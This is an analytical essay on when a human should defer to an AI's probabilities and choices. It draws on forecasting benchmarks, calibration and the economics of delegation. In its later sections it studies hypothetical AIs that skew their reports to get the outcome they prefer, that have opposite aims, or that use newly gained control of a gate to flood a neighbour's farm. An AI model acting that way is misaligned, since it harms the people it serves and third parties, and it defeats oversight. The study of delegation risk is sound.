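Total Trust concerns what the human expects of the AI's probabilities, and the human needs evidence for that expectation. The most direct evidence is a comparison between forecasts the AI made before anyone knew the outcomes and people's forecasts on the same or similar questions. In such comparisons in 2026, the best AI systems did about as well as the best human forecasters on public events that resolve within a few months. But many decisions depend on probabilities that these comparisons don't cover, especially the probability of an outcome under an option that nobody ends up choosing.

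### ForecastBench

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, an ongoing test of AI forecasts. Its questions are about events that haven't happened yet, so an AI can't have learned the answers in training, as Epoch AI notes. Each round has 500 yes-or-no questions. A program generates half of them from data series such as share prices and economic statistics. The other half come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and more often require judgement about one-off events. The AIs are compared with 39 superforecasters, people with exceptional records in earlier forecasting tournaments, who gave their forecasts on a single occasion in July 2024.

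In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were now statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The leading entry, from Cassi AI, had a p-value of 0.41, which means that a gap this large would often arise by chance between two equally accurate forecasters. Entries from xAI and Google DeepMind had p-values between 0.14 and 0.16. Cassi's system was also the first named AI entry to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on the market questions. The institute considers the results more consistent with parity than with an AI lead. It also warns that comparing today's systems with forecasts from 2024 requires a statistical extrapolation that becomes less reliable over time.

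Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although research on forecasting tournaments has found that teams do better than individuals. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* complains that the benchmark instead favors humans, because it compares a single AI with the median of a crowd, which usually beats most of the crowd's members.

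The market questions pose a more serious difficulty. Forecasters on the main leaderboard, human and AI, could see the market's price from ten days before their forecasts were due. A price of 36 cents on a contract that pays a dollar implies a probability of about 0.36, so a forecaster could do fairly well by copying it. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous forum analysis, calculates that copying the price would score 70.9 on the benchmark's index, where 100 is perfect and always saying 50% scores 50. The superforecasters scored 75.6 and Cassi's system 76.6. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the price they had seen. After a correction for the number of tests, no entry did demonstrably better. The institute's own baseline models, which can't search the news, scored only 51.5 when they didn't see the price.

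An AI that owes most of its accuracy to market prices would lose that advantage when forecasting whether one particular house will flood, because there is no market in that. Where a price does exist, the human could read it without the AI. *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026) tested seven language models on 104 football matches. The best model's forecasts two hours before kick-off had an average Brier score of 0.497, compared with 0.498 for bookmakers' closing odds. Matching the bookmakers is impressive, but anyone can look up their odds.

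### Professional forecasters and the Metaculus Cup

The forecasting platform Metaculus compares AI systems, or bots, with current human forecasts. Each season, a team of its professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots answer the same questions. *FutureEval Spring Results* describes the season from January to April 2026. Ten professionals answered 99 questions, of which 63 were yes-or-no, 27 were numerical and 9 were multiple choice. The professionals had three days for each question, and the bots could not see their answers.

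Metaculus scores each question by dividing the probability that the bot team gave to the actual outcome by the professionals' probability, then multiplying the natural logarithm of the result by 100. A negative score favours the professionals.

| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
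| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |

A score of −20 means that the bots typically gave the actual outcome a probability 18% lower than the professionals did. By spring 2026 the difference was about 1%, and the confidence interval makes an average difference of more than about 5% unlikely. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports a score of −0.26 for the following season, too small to distinguish from a tie. Human professionals still took the top four places when Metaculus ranked everyone separately. In February, Metaculus (2026) had projected that AI models would overtake its professionals by mid-2027.

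AI systems have done even better against a wider field. On 5 September 2026, Jeffrey Liang's system became the first AI to win the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting competition with hundreds of entrants. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that other AI systems came second and fifth. The questions included the price of Brent crude oil and whether a hantavirus outbreak would spread beyond the passengers of one ship. Liang estimates that he spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on his system.

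The Cup rewards forecasters who are closest to the truth for longest, which favours a program that can answer every question early and revise its answers at any hour. Its human entrants are also not necessarily the world's best. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, compares such results to exhibition matches.

A human deciding whether to defer only needs to know whether the AI forecasts better than they do, and most people are not professional forecasters. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of Metaculus's own studies and outside research, notes that the median member of the public once ranked second on ForecastBench, behind only the superforecasters, but had fallen to 22nd by October 2025. For someone who would otherwise rely on a hunch about the price of oil, these results are already good evidence for deferring.

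### Calibration

A forecaster can be more accurate than a person and still be poorly calibrated, as when events to which an AI gives 15% happen 30% of the time. One way to detect this is to fit a simple correction to one set of forecasts and see whether it improves the scores on another. The usual correction, Platt scaling, replaces the log-odds of a forecast p, ln(p/(1 − p)), with a + b × (log-odds), where the constants a and b are chosen to best fit past outcomes. For the AI in the earlier example that forecast 0.15 when the risk was 0.3, a = 0.50 and b = 0.77 would turn the 0.15 into 0.3 and leave its correct forecast of 0.9 unchanged.

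Real bots have needed such corrections. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, Platt scaling improved the bots' average Brier score by 0.016 on yes-or-no questions from two quarterly tournaments, and by 0.005 on multiple-choice questions. The review also describes a system whose Brier score on 177 past questions fell from 0.0999 to 0.0934 after correction, which put it ahead of the human crowd's 0.0952. Metaculus distrusts this result because nobody had applied the same correction to the crowd, and because the system may have come across articles that gave away the answers.

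Many bot makers also stop their systems from giving very high or very low probabilities, because one confident mistake can cancel a season's gains. In the autumn 2025 tournament, 38% of the winners did this. This suits a tournament but could be dangerous in some decisions. A bot that never goes below 2% will give 2% to both a flood with a 1-in-50 chance and a dam failure with a 1-in-10,000 chance, although only one may justify leaving home.

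Checking calibration at the one probability that matters takes many forecasts. Suppose floods follow 30% of the AI's 0.15 forecasts, and the human wants to know whether the true risk is above the evacuation threshold of 0.2. Sixty of these forecasts would be followed by about 18 floods, compared with about 12 if the risk were 0.2. But a risk of exactly 0.2 would still produce 18 or more floods about 4% of the time, so the human would want at least sixty forecasts at or near 0.15. The whole spring comparison between bots and professionals had 99 questions, spread over every probability and subject.

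### Acts that nobody takes

In the flood example, evacuating doesn't affect the river, so the human can judge the forecast in the morning whether they stay or leave. Most decisions aren't like this, because people usually act to change what happens.

Suppose the human can instead protect the house with sandbags, which lower the value of the night by 10 whatever happens. A dry house is again worth 100 and a flooded one 0. The AI puts the probability that the house will flood at 0.1 with sandbags and 0.3 without them. Laying them is then worth 0.9 × 100 − 10 = 80, and leaving them off is worth 70, so the AI tells the human to lay them. But if the sandbags are useless and the true probability is 0.1 either way, the human would do better to leave them off, which is really worth 90.

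The human could not detect this mistake from any record of the AI's forecasts. The human lays the sandbags every night and the house floods on one night in ten, so the AI's forecast of 0.1 is perfectly calibrated. Its forecast of 0.3 for a night without sandbags is never tested. In Savage's terms, the state determines whether the house would flood with sandbags and whether it would flood without them, but the human can observe only one of the two each night.

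The human could find the mistake by leaving the sandbags off on some nights. They would have to choose those nights at random, because if they left them off only when the river looked low, there would be few floods however well sandbags worked. Each of these nights would lose 10 units of utility by the AI's figures. A household might accept that loss to test sandbags, but nobody can repeat a marriage or an election, and few patients would agree to choose at random whether to have an operation.

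Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* illustrates the same problem with an election. If voters turn to the Democrats because the economy is already weak, a weak economy next year is more likely given a Democratic victory, even if Democratic policies do the economy no harm. A forecaster can give that probability correctly, and a voter who read it as the effect of voting Democratic would still choose badly. An AI could try to separate the effect from the correlation by making forecasts for many combinations of background conditions, such as the present state of the economy or a war. At least one company does something like this, but there are no studies of how well it works.

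Conditional forecasts, which give the probability of one event if another occurs, are the closest thing to these probabilities that anyone can score. Astral Codex Ten reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier and found AI systems significantly worse at them than at ordinary questions. Experts there expected gradual improvement but thought that AI systems were still behind the top superforecasters. The institute has also used Freeciv, a computer strategy game. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one move and see what follows, so they can score forecasts for both the act taken and the act not taken. A good result would support trusting an AI's forecasts of what acts would do in the game, but would support trusting its forecasts outside the game only if its errors there were similar.

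### From past questions to new ones

Whenever we rely on a forecaster's record, we have to ask whether the new questions resemble the old ones. The Metaculus tournaments show that a good record predicts good forecasts when they do. For the spring comparison, Metaculus chose its ten bots by their scores on 198 questions that the professionals never answered. Those bots nearly matched the professionals on the other 99 questions. Choosing by record made a large difference. In the summer season, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 against the professionals, compared with −0.26 for the top ten.

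Both sets of questions came from the same weekly supply, and Metaculus picked the professionals' share largely at random, but the questions behind a person's own decisions aren't selected that way. *AI forecasting in 2026* cites research in which language models' accuracy on true-or-false questions fell by 21.5% over four years as their training data aged. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) cites another study, which found that forecasting skill varied by subject and type of question. Good Judgment says its clients ask about emerging risks or new geopolitical situations with little data, and that these questions look different from many of ForecastBench's.

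The most obvious difference is how long the questions take to resolve. The Cup covers four months, and no AI system of the present kind has existed long enough to have a record on questions that take a decade. The systems still give probabilities for such questions. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes asking one whether respiratory infections in the United States would halve by 2040. After five minutes' research, it gave a probability of 7%. The system's accuracy on next month's oil price is only weak evidence of whether that forecast is good.

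Even over short horizons, forecasts on some subjects have been poor. Astral Codex Ten reports that both human and AI superforecasters have underestimated the speed of AI progress year after year. In the summer of 2026, they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, seven famous problems in mathematics, within the year. Because advances in AI are closely related, these misses may amount to one large error rather than many independent ones. Still, a system's success at forecasting elections gives a human little reason to take its forecasts about AI progress at face value.

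### The probabilities behind the choice

When the AI makes the decision itself, the probabilities that matter are the ones that guide its choice. These can differ from the number that a tournament scores, because that number is often the product of several steps. Cassi's system, for example, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and collects forecasts from several models, then has another model examine their reasoning and produce the final figure. Other systems take a median of repeated forecasts or apply Platt scaling. If the human asks one of the underlying models whether to evacuate, its choice may not reflect the final figures on which the system's good record is based.

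The human can test whether the AI acts on the probabilities it reports by varying the stakes. If the AI reports a flood probability of 0.3, staying home is worth 70, so an AI with the human's utilities should choose to evacuate whenever evacuating is worth more than 70. If it keeps choosing to stay until evacuating is worth 85, it is acting as though the probability were 0.15. The test assumes that the AI has the human's utilities, because an AI that disliked evacuations more than the human does could behave the same way.

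Betting results come closer to testing choices. The company FutureSearch bets on the prediction market Kalshi when its AI's probability differs from the market's, and its $100,000 portfolio grew by 6% between June and September 2026. This suggests that someone can profit by acting on the AI's probabilities. It doesn't show that a language model would act on its own probabilities if it made the choices itself. It is safer to take only the probability from the AI and combine it with the human's own utilities to calculate the best act.

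### Can people tell good advice from bad?

A human who sees the AI's forecast before acting doesn't have to follow it every time. If people could recognise when the AI is wrong, they would need much less evidence about its general reliability.

*AI forecasting in 2026* cites an experiment with 991 participants in which people with an assistant running GPT-4 Turbo, a much older model, made forecasts that were 24% to 28% more accurate. An average improvement doesn't show that people can tell when to follow the AI. If only the AI is right on twenty of a hundred yes-or-no questions, and only the person is right on ten, someone who always follows the AI gains ten correct answers without any discernment. Someone who could tell the cases apart would gain twenty. To measure discernment, an experiment has to report separately how often people accept advice that is better than their own judgement and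 how often they reject advice that is worse.

A person could catch some of the mistakes that bots make. Bot makers told Metaculus that some systems treated open questions as settled, and one bot lost 80 points on a single question because of an error over units. A slightly wrong probability is much harder to notice. The human by the river could not tell from a forecast of 0.15 alone that it should have been 0.3.

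Relying on the AI could also weaken people's ability to judge it. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) propose in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* that trust in AI as a source of knowledge should rest partly on demonstrated competence, and they warn that such systems may erode people's own skills. Someone who stops making forecasts also stops building a track record to compare with the AI's.

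### Where the evidence is good enough

There is good evidence that the AI has better probabilities than an ordinary person on short-term questions about public events, provided that the person's action doesn't affect the answer and the AI has a record of live forecasts on similar questions. For someone with a professional's skill, the evidence suggests that the two are about equally accurate. It would then make little difference who decides, and the case for deferring would rest on speed and cost.

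The evidence is much weaker for very small probabilities, for outcomes many years away and for situations unlike those in the record. It is weakest for what would happen under acts that nobody takes, because a longer record of the same kind wouldn't help there. Many of the decisions people would most like to hand over, such as choosing a career or a medical treatment, depend on predictions of this kind. For some treatments, randomised trials have compared the alternatives, so an AI that uses their results has evidence about both acts. There is usually no such trial for a career, and an AI's success at predicting elections is little evidence that it can predict how someone's life would have gone in a career they didn't choose.

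The flood warning is one of the easier cases because the human's actions don't affect whether the river rises, and the outcome is known by morning. Results from general forecasting tournaments are weak evidence of who forecasts this river better, but the human can write down the AI's forecast and their own each evening before looking at the water, then compare their accuracy after enough nights when the river is near the flood threshold.

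## How far may the AI's utility function differ from the human's?

Suppose the human has kept this record and found that the AI forecasts the river better than they do. The AI may still value the outcomes differently, which would make the argument's second premise false. How much this difference matters depends on whether it ever changes what the AI does.

In the flood decision, the human values a dry night at home at 100, a flood at 0 and evacuating at 80. Suppose the AI agrees about the first two but values evacuating at 75. It will evacuate only when its flood probability is above 0.25, instead of 0.2. But that probability will be either 0.3 or 0.05, so the AI makes the same choices as before, and letting it decide is still worth 92 to the human. The AI could value evacuating at anything between 70 and 95 and still make the same choices. Below 70, it would always stay home and the human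 would get 90, the same as by deciding alone. Above 95, it would evacuate every night and the human would get only 80.

The range is this wide because neither report is close to the threshold. Suppose instead that every report between 0 and 0.4 is equally likely. The human's expected utility would then be 80 alone and 85 when deferring to an AI with the same utilities. An AI that values evacuating at 75 keeps the human home when its report is between 0.2 and 0.25, although the human would rather leave. These mistakes lower the human's expected utility by about 0.3. The loss is 1.25 if the AI values evacuating at 70. If it values evacuating at 60, the loss is 5, which cancels the whole gain from delegating. Doubling the difference in utilities quadruples the loss, because wrong choices are twice as likely and lose twice as much on average.

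For any decision, the loss from the difference in utility functions also has a limit. If both functions are on the same scale and differ by at most e on every outcome the decision could lead to, the AI can overrate its chosen act by at most e and underrate the best act by at most e. Its choice is therefore at most 2e worse than the best one. If the human would adopt the AI's probabilities, delegating is better than deciding alone whenever the AI's information is worth more than 2e.

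### Delegating every decision

In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025), Herrmann, Qian and colleagues analyse this trade-off between better beliefs and different values. They say that a person deciding whether to delegate should consider how accurate the AI's beliefs are, how closely its values match the person's own, and its reach, meaning the actions available to it and the decisions it will face.

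They begin with a person who is willing to delegate every decision. If the AI has the person's utilities, this willingness is equivalent to Total Trust. If its utilities may differ, the condition also restricts what the AI values. Let k be a possible profile of the AI, meaning its probabilities and its utilities together. Let u be the human's utility function and vₖ the utility function of an AI with profile k. As before, H gives the human's estimates, and Aₖ gives the estimates of an AI with profile k. The theorem says that the human expects to do at least as well by delegating, in every decision, if and only if the following holds for every pair of acts a and b and every profile k:

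if H(u(a) | k) > H(u(b) | k), then Aₖ(vₖ(a)) > Aₖ(vₖ(b)).

If the human would prefer a to b after learning exactly what the AI believes and values, then the AI must prefer a to b as well. It follows that if the AI thinks X more likely than Y, a human who learns this about the AI's beliefs and values must think X at least as likely as Y.

The theorem assumes that the AI is certain of its own beliefs and utilities, which rules out the modest experts of the earlier examples. It also assumes that any two acts can be combined into a third, which is to do one if some event occurs and the other if it doesn't. Finally, it assumes that some acts guarantee a better or a worse outcome, and that an AI indifferent between two acts might choose either.

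The proof relies mainly on combined acts, which are plans in which the act performed depends on the AI's profile. Suppose the human would prefer a after learning that the AI has profile k, but an AI with that profile would choose b. We can then construct two plans that differ only if the AI has profile k, in which case one performs a and the other b. An AI with profile k is certain that it has this profile, so it ignores the rest of each plan and chooses the one with b. With any other profile, its choice makes no difference. The human therefore expects to lose by delegating the choice between these plans.

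Even a small difference in utilities can fail this test. Suppose the AI that values evacuating at 75 reports a flood probability of 0.3, and a neighbour offers a barrier that would lower it to 0.23. Staying behind the barrier is worth 77 to both the human and the AI. The human values evacuating at 80 and would still leave, but the AI would stay, so the human would lose 3 by deferring to it.

Herrmann and colleagues conclude that universal delegation requires near-perfect alignment, and suggest that this helps explain why full automation might be inadvisable even with capable AI systems. The theorem gives that suggestion only limited support, because under it any expected loss in any possible decision is a failure, however small the loss and even if the decision will never come up. A person who hands over a thousand decisions could reasonably accept small losses in some for larger gains in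 the rest.

### Delegating one kind of decision

The condition is much weaker if the human delegates only a limited class of decisions. Herrmann and colleagues illustrate this with bets that cost x and pay 1 if it rains, where the human doesn't yet know x. The human thinks rain is 50% likely. The AI's probability is either 0.6 or 0.4, and the human considers the AI so underconfident that hearing 0.6 would make them certain it will rain, and hearing 0.4 would make them certain it won't.

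Delegating is never worse than deciding alone here. If x is below 0.4, both the human and the AI would accept the bet, and if x is above 0.6, both would refuse it. If x is between 0.4 and 0.6, the AI accepts only when it will rain. At a price of 0.5, the human expects to break even by deciding alone and to gain 0.25 by delegating.

However, the human would disagree with some of the AI's choices after hearing its probability. If the price is 0.9 and the AI's probability is 0.6, the AI refuses a bet that the human is now certain to win. This doesn't count against delegating, because a human deciding alone, with a probability of 50%, would also have refused the bet. It would count against delegating if the class included a bet at 0.9 that is cancelled unless the AI's probability is 0.6. The human alone would accept that bet and expect to gain 0.05, while the AI would refuse it.

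The AI in this example shares the human's utilities, and Herrmann, Chari and colleagues (2026) describe the example as a disagreement about beliefs in the published version of the paper. The flood example shows that limiting the class of decisions can make differences in utilities harmless too. An AI that values evacuating at 75 is as good as a perfectly aligned one if the human delegates only the choice between staying and evacuating and the AI always reports a probability of 0.3 or 0.05.

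Another example in the paper does involve different utilities. A box contains −5, 3 or 8 with equal probability, and Alice can open it and receive the contents or leave it and receive nothing. Opening it is worth 2 on average, so she would open it on her own. She could instead let Bob decide. Bob learns one of the two values that the box does not contain, but he values opening the box at either 4 more or 3 less than Alice does, and she considers both equally likely. This is a real difference in utilities because Bob adds the constant only to opening the box.

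| Values still possible | Average | Bob with Alice's utilities | Bob with +4 | Bob with −3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 or 8 | 5.5 | Open | Open | Open |
| −5 or 8 | 1.5 | Open | Open | Leave |
| −5 or 3 | −1 | Leave | Open | Leave |
| Alice's expected payoff | | 2.33 | 2 | 1.83 |

Delegating is worth the average of 2 and 1.83, or 23/12 (about 1.92), so Alice should decide for herself. Bob's information would have been worth 0.33 if he had shared her utilities, but the difference in their utilities reduces the value of delegating by 0.42. If he had valued opening the box at up to 1 more or 1.5 less than she does, the difference would not have reduced it.

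Herrmann and colleagues also advise Alice not to delegate, but the decision is closer than it looks from their figures. They score each option by its losses minus its gains, so lower is better, and report −0.92 for Bob and −2 for Alice. Bob's score leaves out two gains in their appendix, a 3 and an 8. Including them brings it to −1.83.

In a further example, Herrmann and colleagues' advice is wrong by the standard of expected payoff. The box now contains −400, 25, 100 or 225, so Alice would leave it closed and get 0. Bob again learns one value that it doesn't contain, and he charges $50. He values each sum at its square root, with a minus sign for losses. If he can rule out −400, he opens the box, which is worth about 117 to Alice on average. He also opens it if he can rule out 25, although this loses her 25 on average. In the other two cases he leaves it closed. His choices are worth about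 $23 to Alice before his fee, so she should hire him for $20 but not for $50, even if he charged the $50 only when he opened the box. Herrmann and colleagues describe Bob as risk-averse and say that this protects Alice from the large loss. But his utility function shrinks large losses as well as large gains, which is why he takes a gamble that she would refuse.

### Discretion for a biased expert

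Economists have studied this problem since about 1980, when Bengt Holmström wrote *On the Theory of Delegation*. In their version, a principal, such as a head office, relies on an agent who knows more but wants something slightly different, and the principal can't use payments to change the agent's behaviour. *Delegation without Priors* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard model. The decision is a number. The principal wants it to match the state of the world, and the agent wants it to be higher by a fixed amount b, called the bias. Each loses the square of the distance between the decision and their own ideal, so the principal always loses b² when the agent has full discretion.

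Suppose the river will rise by between 0 and 1 metre, with every level equally likely, and the human wants a barrier exactly as high as the river rises. The AI knows how far the river will rise but always prefers a barrier 0.2 metres higher than the human wants.

| Who chooses the height | Human's average loss |
|---|---|
| The human, without advice | 0.083 |
| The human, after hearing the AI's report | 0.061 |
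| The AI, up to any height | 0.040 |
| The AI, up to 0.8 metres | 0.029 |

Without advice, the human does best to build a barrier of 0.5 metres. Asking the AI is of limited help, because an AI that wants a higher barrier has a reason to exaggerate. At best, the AI can tell the human whether the river will rise by more than 0.1 metres. The human then builds a barrier of 0.55 metres if it will and 0.05 metres if it won't. The AI has no reason to lie about this, because at a rise of exactly 0.1 metres it would like a barrier of 0.3 metres, which is equally far from both.

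Letting the AI choose loses less, and limiting the height to 0.8 metres improves the result further. The AI reaches that limit whenever the river will rise by more than 0.6 metres. The rise in those cases averages 0.8 metres, so the limit is the height the human would have chosen for them. With a bias of 0.1, the best limit would be 0.9 metres. This fits the Ally Principle in economics, that a more aligned agent receives more discretion (*Delegation in Veto Bargaining*, 2020). But Anesi and Seidmann (2009) show in *Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States* that the principle can fail for small changes in bias when there are finitely many states.

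*Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein, 2002) shows that a principal does better by delegating to a better-informed agent than by asking for advice, as long as the conflict between them is not too large relative to the principal's uncertainty. Keeping a veto usually makes the principal worse off unless the conflict is extreme. Asking the AI only for its probabilities and making the decision oneself works if the AI reports them honestly, whatever it wants the human to do. If the AI skews its reports to get the decision it wants, the human may lose more by asking than by delegating.

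Dessein's result requires the principal to know the agent's bias, which Herrmann and colleagues consider unrealistic for AI systems. Rush, Smirnov and Wait (2010) find in *Communication Breakdown* that asking for advice can be better than delegating when the bias is uncertain. Dessein's result also depends on the decision being a matter of degree. *Accept or Reject* contrasts such decisions with those that have only two options. In the original flood decision, an AI that values evacuating at 75 has no reason to misreport a probability of 0.3 or 0.05, because the human would respond to each report exactly as the AI wants, so asking it is as good as letting it decide.

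Limits on discretion can also fail. An AI that always wanted the highest possible barrier would build up to the limit every time, so its choice would reveal nothing about the river. Hu and Lei's *The optimality of (stochastic) veto delegation* (2022) makes this point about any agent whose preferences do not depend on the state of the world. A paper by He and colleagues considers a principal who has no idea how likely the different states are and wants to minimize the worst-case loss. For such a principal, no fixed limit does better than both full discretion and no discretion, and full discretion is best when the agent's bias is at most half the range of possible states.

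Choosing the limits at random helps. Under the rule that He and colleagues derive, the agent can always choose a low default, can never choose anything just above it, and is sometimes allowed a range of higher options. This lowers the worst expected loss from 0.25 to 0.17 when the bias is 0.5, but only from 0.040 to 0.039 when the bias is 0.2. The rule is still the best one if the principal knows only an upper limit on the bias, which is more realistic for an AI than knowing the exact figure.

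### An AI that may want the opposite

A fixed bias leaves the AI wanting roughly what the human wants. The human may instead suspect that the AI has opposite aims, at least some of the time. In *Should one trust experts?* (Duijf 2021), a layperson must choose between two options, one of which serves their interests. They pick it with probability L on their own, and an expert correctly identifies it with probability E. The expert's interests match the layperson's with probability α and are otherwise directly opposed. Deferring is then advisable if and only if

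αE + (1 − α)(1 − E) ≥ L.

If L is 0.6 and E is 0.8, the expert is worth following only if α is at least 2/3. With the same L, even a perfect expert is worth following only if α is at least 0.6. If α is below 1/2, a more competent expert gives worse advice, because the expert is better at identifying the option that harms the layperson.

The same calculation applies to the original flood decision, where an AI that shares the human's utilities gives them an expected utility of 92. An AI with exactly the opposite utilities would stay when it reports 0.3 and evacuate when it reports 0.05, giving them 78. Delegating therefore beats the 90 the human gets by deciding alone only if the probability of shared utilities is at least 0.86. A perfect forecaster would give the human 98 if it shared their utilities and 72 if it had the opposite ones, which lowers the required probability to 0.69. If the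 probability of shared utilities is 1/2, delegating to either forecaster gives 85, so better forecasts don't help.

Limits on what the AI may do can make a possible conflict less dangerous. *Leveraging private information when interests diverge* (Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof, 2026) describes a manager and a better-informed worker who, with probability q, agree about which of three projects is best. When they disagree, the worker prefers the project that is worst for the manager. With the payoffs in the paper's example, the manager should allow all three projects if q is above 0.7, forbid the project the worker would choose in a conflict if q is between about 0.52 and 0.7, and allow only one project if q is lower. At q = 0.6, forbidding one project gives the manager an expected payoff of 70, compared with 60 for allowing all three and 64 for allowing only one.

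In laboratory experiments with this game, managers who delegated imposed tighter restrictions as conflict became more likely. But how often managers delegated rather than asked for advice showed no significant upward or downward trend as the two sides' interests became more closely matched.

### Reach

An AI may also have options that the human lacks, or face decisions that the human never would. Herrmann and colleagues give the examples of sophisticated manipulation and high-stakes automated negotiations. They use boxes to illustrate how a wider range of decisions can be beneficial. Alice meets one of three boxes at random, and opening them is worth 2, 0 and −1.67 on average. She refuses to open the last, so her expected payoff is 2/3. Bob has the same beliefs and utilities but meets one of five boxes at random, Alice's three and two more worth 2.5 and 5. His expected payoff is 1.9. Alice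 should let him choose on her behalf even if he keeps 1 unit for himself.

Reach can lower the payoff even when beliefs and utilities are identical. If Bob's two extra boxes contained only losses, he would refuse them and his expected payoff would fall to 0.4. He would make no mistakes, but he would have fewer chances to open a good box.

When the AI's utilities differ from the human's, giving the AI more options can make the difference matter less. An AI that values evacuating at 96 would evacuate every night, leaving the human with a utility of 80. Suppose it gains control of a gate that can send the water into an empty reservoir, an outcome that both it and the human value at 99. The AI will use the gate, so overvaluing evacuation no longer affects its choice. Herrmann and colleagues note that a person could even gain by delegating to an agent that tries to minimise their payoff, if the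 agent's worst option for them is better than their own best one.

Greater reach can also turn a small difference in utility functions into a larger loss, because the stakes are higher. Suppose the AI gives harm to other people 90% of the weight that the human gives it. It might then accept an act that benefits the human by 9.5 units but, by the human's utility function, does 10 units of harm to others, a net loss of 0.5. If the AI controlled every dam in the region, the same difference could lead it to accept a benefit of 95,000 for a harm of 100,000, a net loss of 5,000.

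The most dangerous differences may concern outcomes that neither the human nor the AI could previously bring about. Suppose the AI agrees with the human about staying dry, flooding and evacuating, and then gains control of a gate that keeps the house dry by flooding a neighbour's farm. The human values that outcome at 30, but the AI values it at 98. Before the AI had the gate, letting it decide was worth 92 to the human, and nothing it did could have revealed the disagreement. With the gate, letting it decide is worth only 30 to the human, because it opens the gate every night.

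## How could a human establish that the AI has the same utility function?

The AI with the gate had agreed with the human about every earlier choice, but it valued a flooded farm very differently. The human could have caught that difference by asking in advance whether the AI would flood the farm. Other differences are harder to find, because choices depend on both probabilities and utilities. Two agents can therefore agree about every possible choice between acts and still have different utility functions.

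### Two explanations of the same choices

Suppose an AI has watched the human's choices in the original flood example. It explains them by assuming that the human thinks a flood is 20% likely instead of 10%, values every outcome in a flood half as much as they really do, and values every outcome on a dry night 1.125 times as much as they really do.

| | Probability of a flood | Stay (flood / dry) | Evacuate (flood / dry) | Expected utility of staying | Expected utility of evacuating |
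|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real beliefs and utilities | 0.1 | 0 / 100 | 80 / 80 | 90 | 80 |
| Rescaled beliefs and utilities | 0.2 | 0 / 112.5 | 40 / 90 | 90 | 80 |

The two rows also give the same expected utility for every other act. Each outcome adds its utility multiplied by the probability of the state to an act's expected utility. Doubling the probability of a flood and halving the utilities in that state leaves this product unchanged, and so does replacing 0.9 × 100 with 0.8 × 112.5. The AI therefore couldn't work out which row is right from the human's choices, however many it observed.

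An observer can do the same with almost any probabilities. Let p(s) be the human's real probability for state s, and u(s, o) the utility of outcome o in that state. Take any other probabilities q that are above zero wherever p is, and define

v(s, o) = p(s) × u(s, o) / q(s).

If q(s) × v(s, o) equals p(s) × u(s, o) for every state s and outcome o, then probabilities q and utilities v fit the human's choices exactly as well as probabilities p and utilities u do. For example, a human who seems to think a flood is 10% likely might instead think it is 1% likely and care ten times as much about what happens in one.

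If the AI only has to predict or copy the human's choices, it can use either row. But the two rows can lead to different choices if the AI combines the utilities with its own, better probabilities, as the argument for deference recommends. Suppose the AI's probability of a flood is 0.3. With the real utilities, evacuating is worth 80 and staying 70, so the AI evacuates. With the rescaled utilities, staying is worth 78.75 and evacuating 75, so it stays. It would then evacuate only if the probability were above 0.36, whereas the human's real threshold is 0.2. Since the AI always reports 0.3 or 0.05, it would never evacuate. Letting it decide would be worth 90 to the human, the same as deciding without its forecast, instead of the 92 they would get if it used the real utilities.

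The AI could have avoided the mistake by updating the probability it attributed to the human instead of replacing it. By the human's figures, the AI's data lead it to a flood probability of 0.3 on 60% of flood nights and about 16% of dry nights. Starting from 0.2, this evidence raises the probability of a flood to 0.49. Evacuating then has a higher expected utility than staying (65.5 versus 57.3), even with the rescaled utilities. The method works for any evidence, as long as the human and the AI agree on how likely that evidence is in each state. An AI that merely has more data than the human can therefore act well without knowing the human's utilities separately. But if the AI thinks the human was wrong about how often the river floods, it has to correct the human's starting probability, so it needs to know what that probability was.

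An observer also can't tell from a human's choices how good one state is compared with another. Suppose the observer adds 50 to the utility of every outcome in a flood. This raises the expected utility of staying and evacuating by the same amount, so the human's choice between them stays the same whatever the probability of a flood. But evacuating during a flood now has a utility of 130, which is more than the 100 for a dry night at home. An AI that had learned these utilities and controlled a dam would evacuate the human and then cause a flood.

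### Savage's assumption

Savage's theorem gives a coherent person a unique pair of probabilities and utilities only because it is restricted to utility functions that assign an outcome the same utility in every state, a condition economists call state-independence. The rescaled utilities violate this condition because evacuating has a utility of 40 in a flood and 90 on a dry night.

Real utilities may also violate state-independence, the assumption that how much someone values an outcome doesn't depend on which state of the world occurs. In a 1971 letter to Savage, the economist Robert Aumann described a man whose wife is about to have a dangerous operation. The man may think she has an even chance of surviving but still prefer winning $100 if she lives to winning $100 if a coin lands heads, because the money would mean little to him without her. Anyone who assumed state-independence would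 wrongly conclude from this preference that he thinks she will probably live. In the flood example, a hotel room in town might be worth more to someone whose home has flooded.

One response is to describe the outcomes more finely, so that "evacuated from a flood" and "evacuated for nothing" are different outcomes. But Savage's theorem relies on acts that have the same outcome in every state, and evacuating would no longer be one of them.

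The economist Edi Karni points out that satisfying Savage's conditions doesn't show that a person's utilities are state-independent. In the flood example, the real and rescaled rows produce identical preferences, so if one satisfies the conditions, the other does too. A human with the rescaled beliefs would pass every test, but the theorem would assign them a probability of 0.1 when they believe 0.2.

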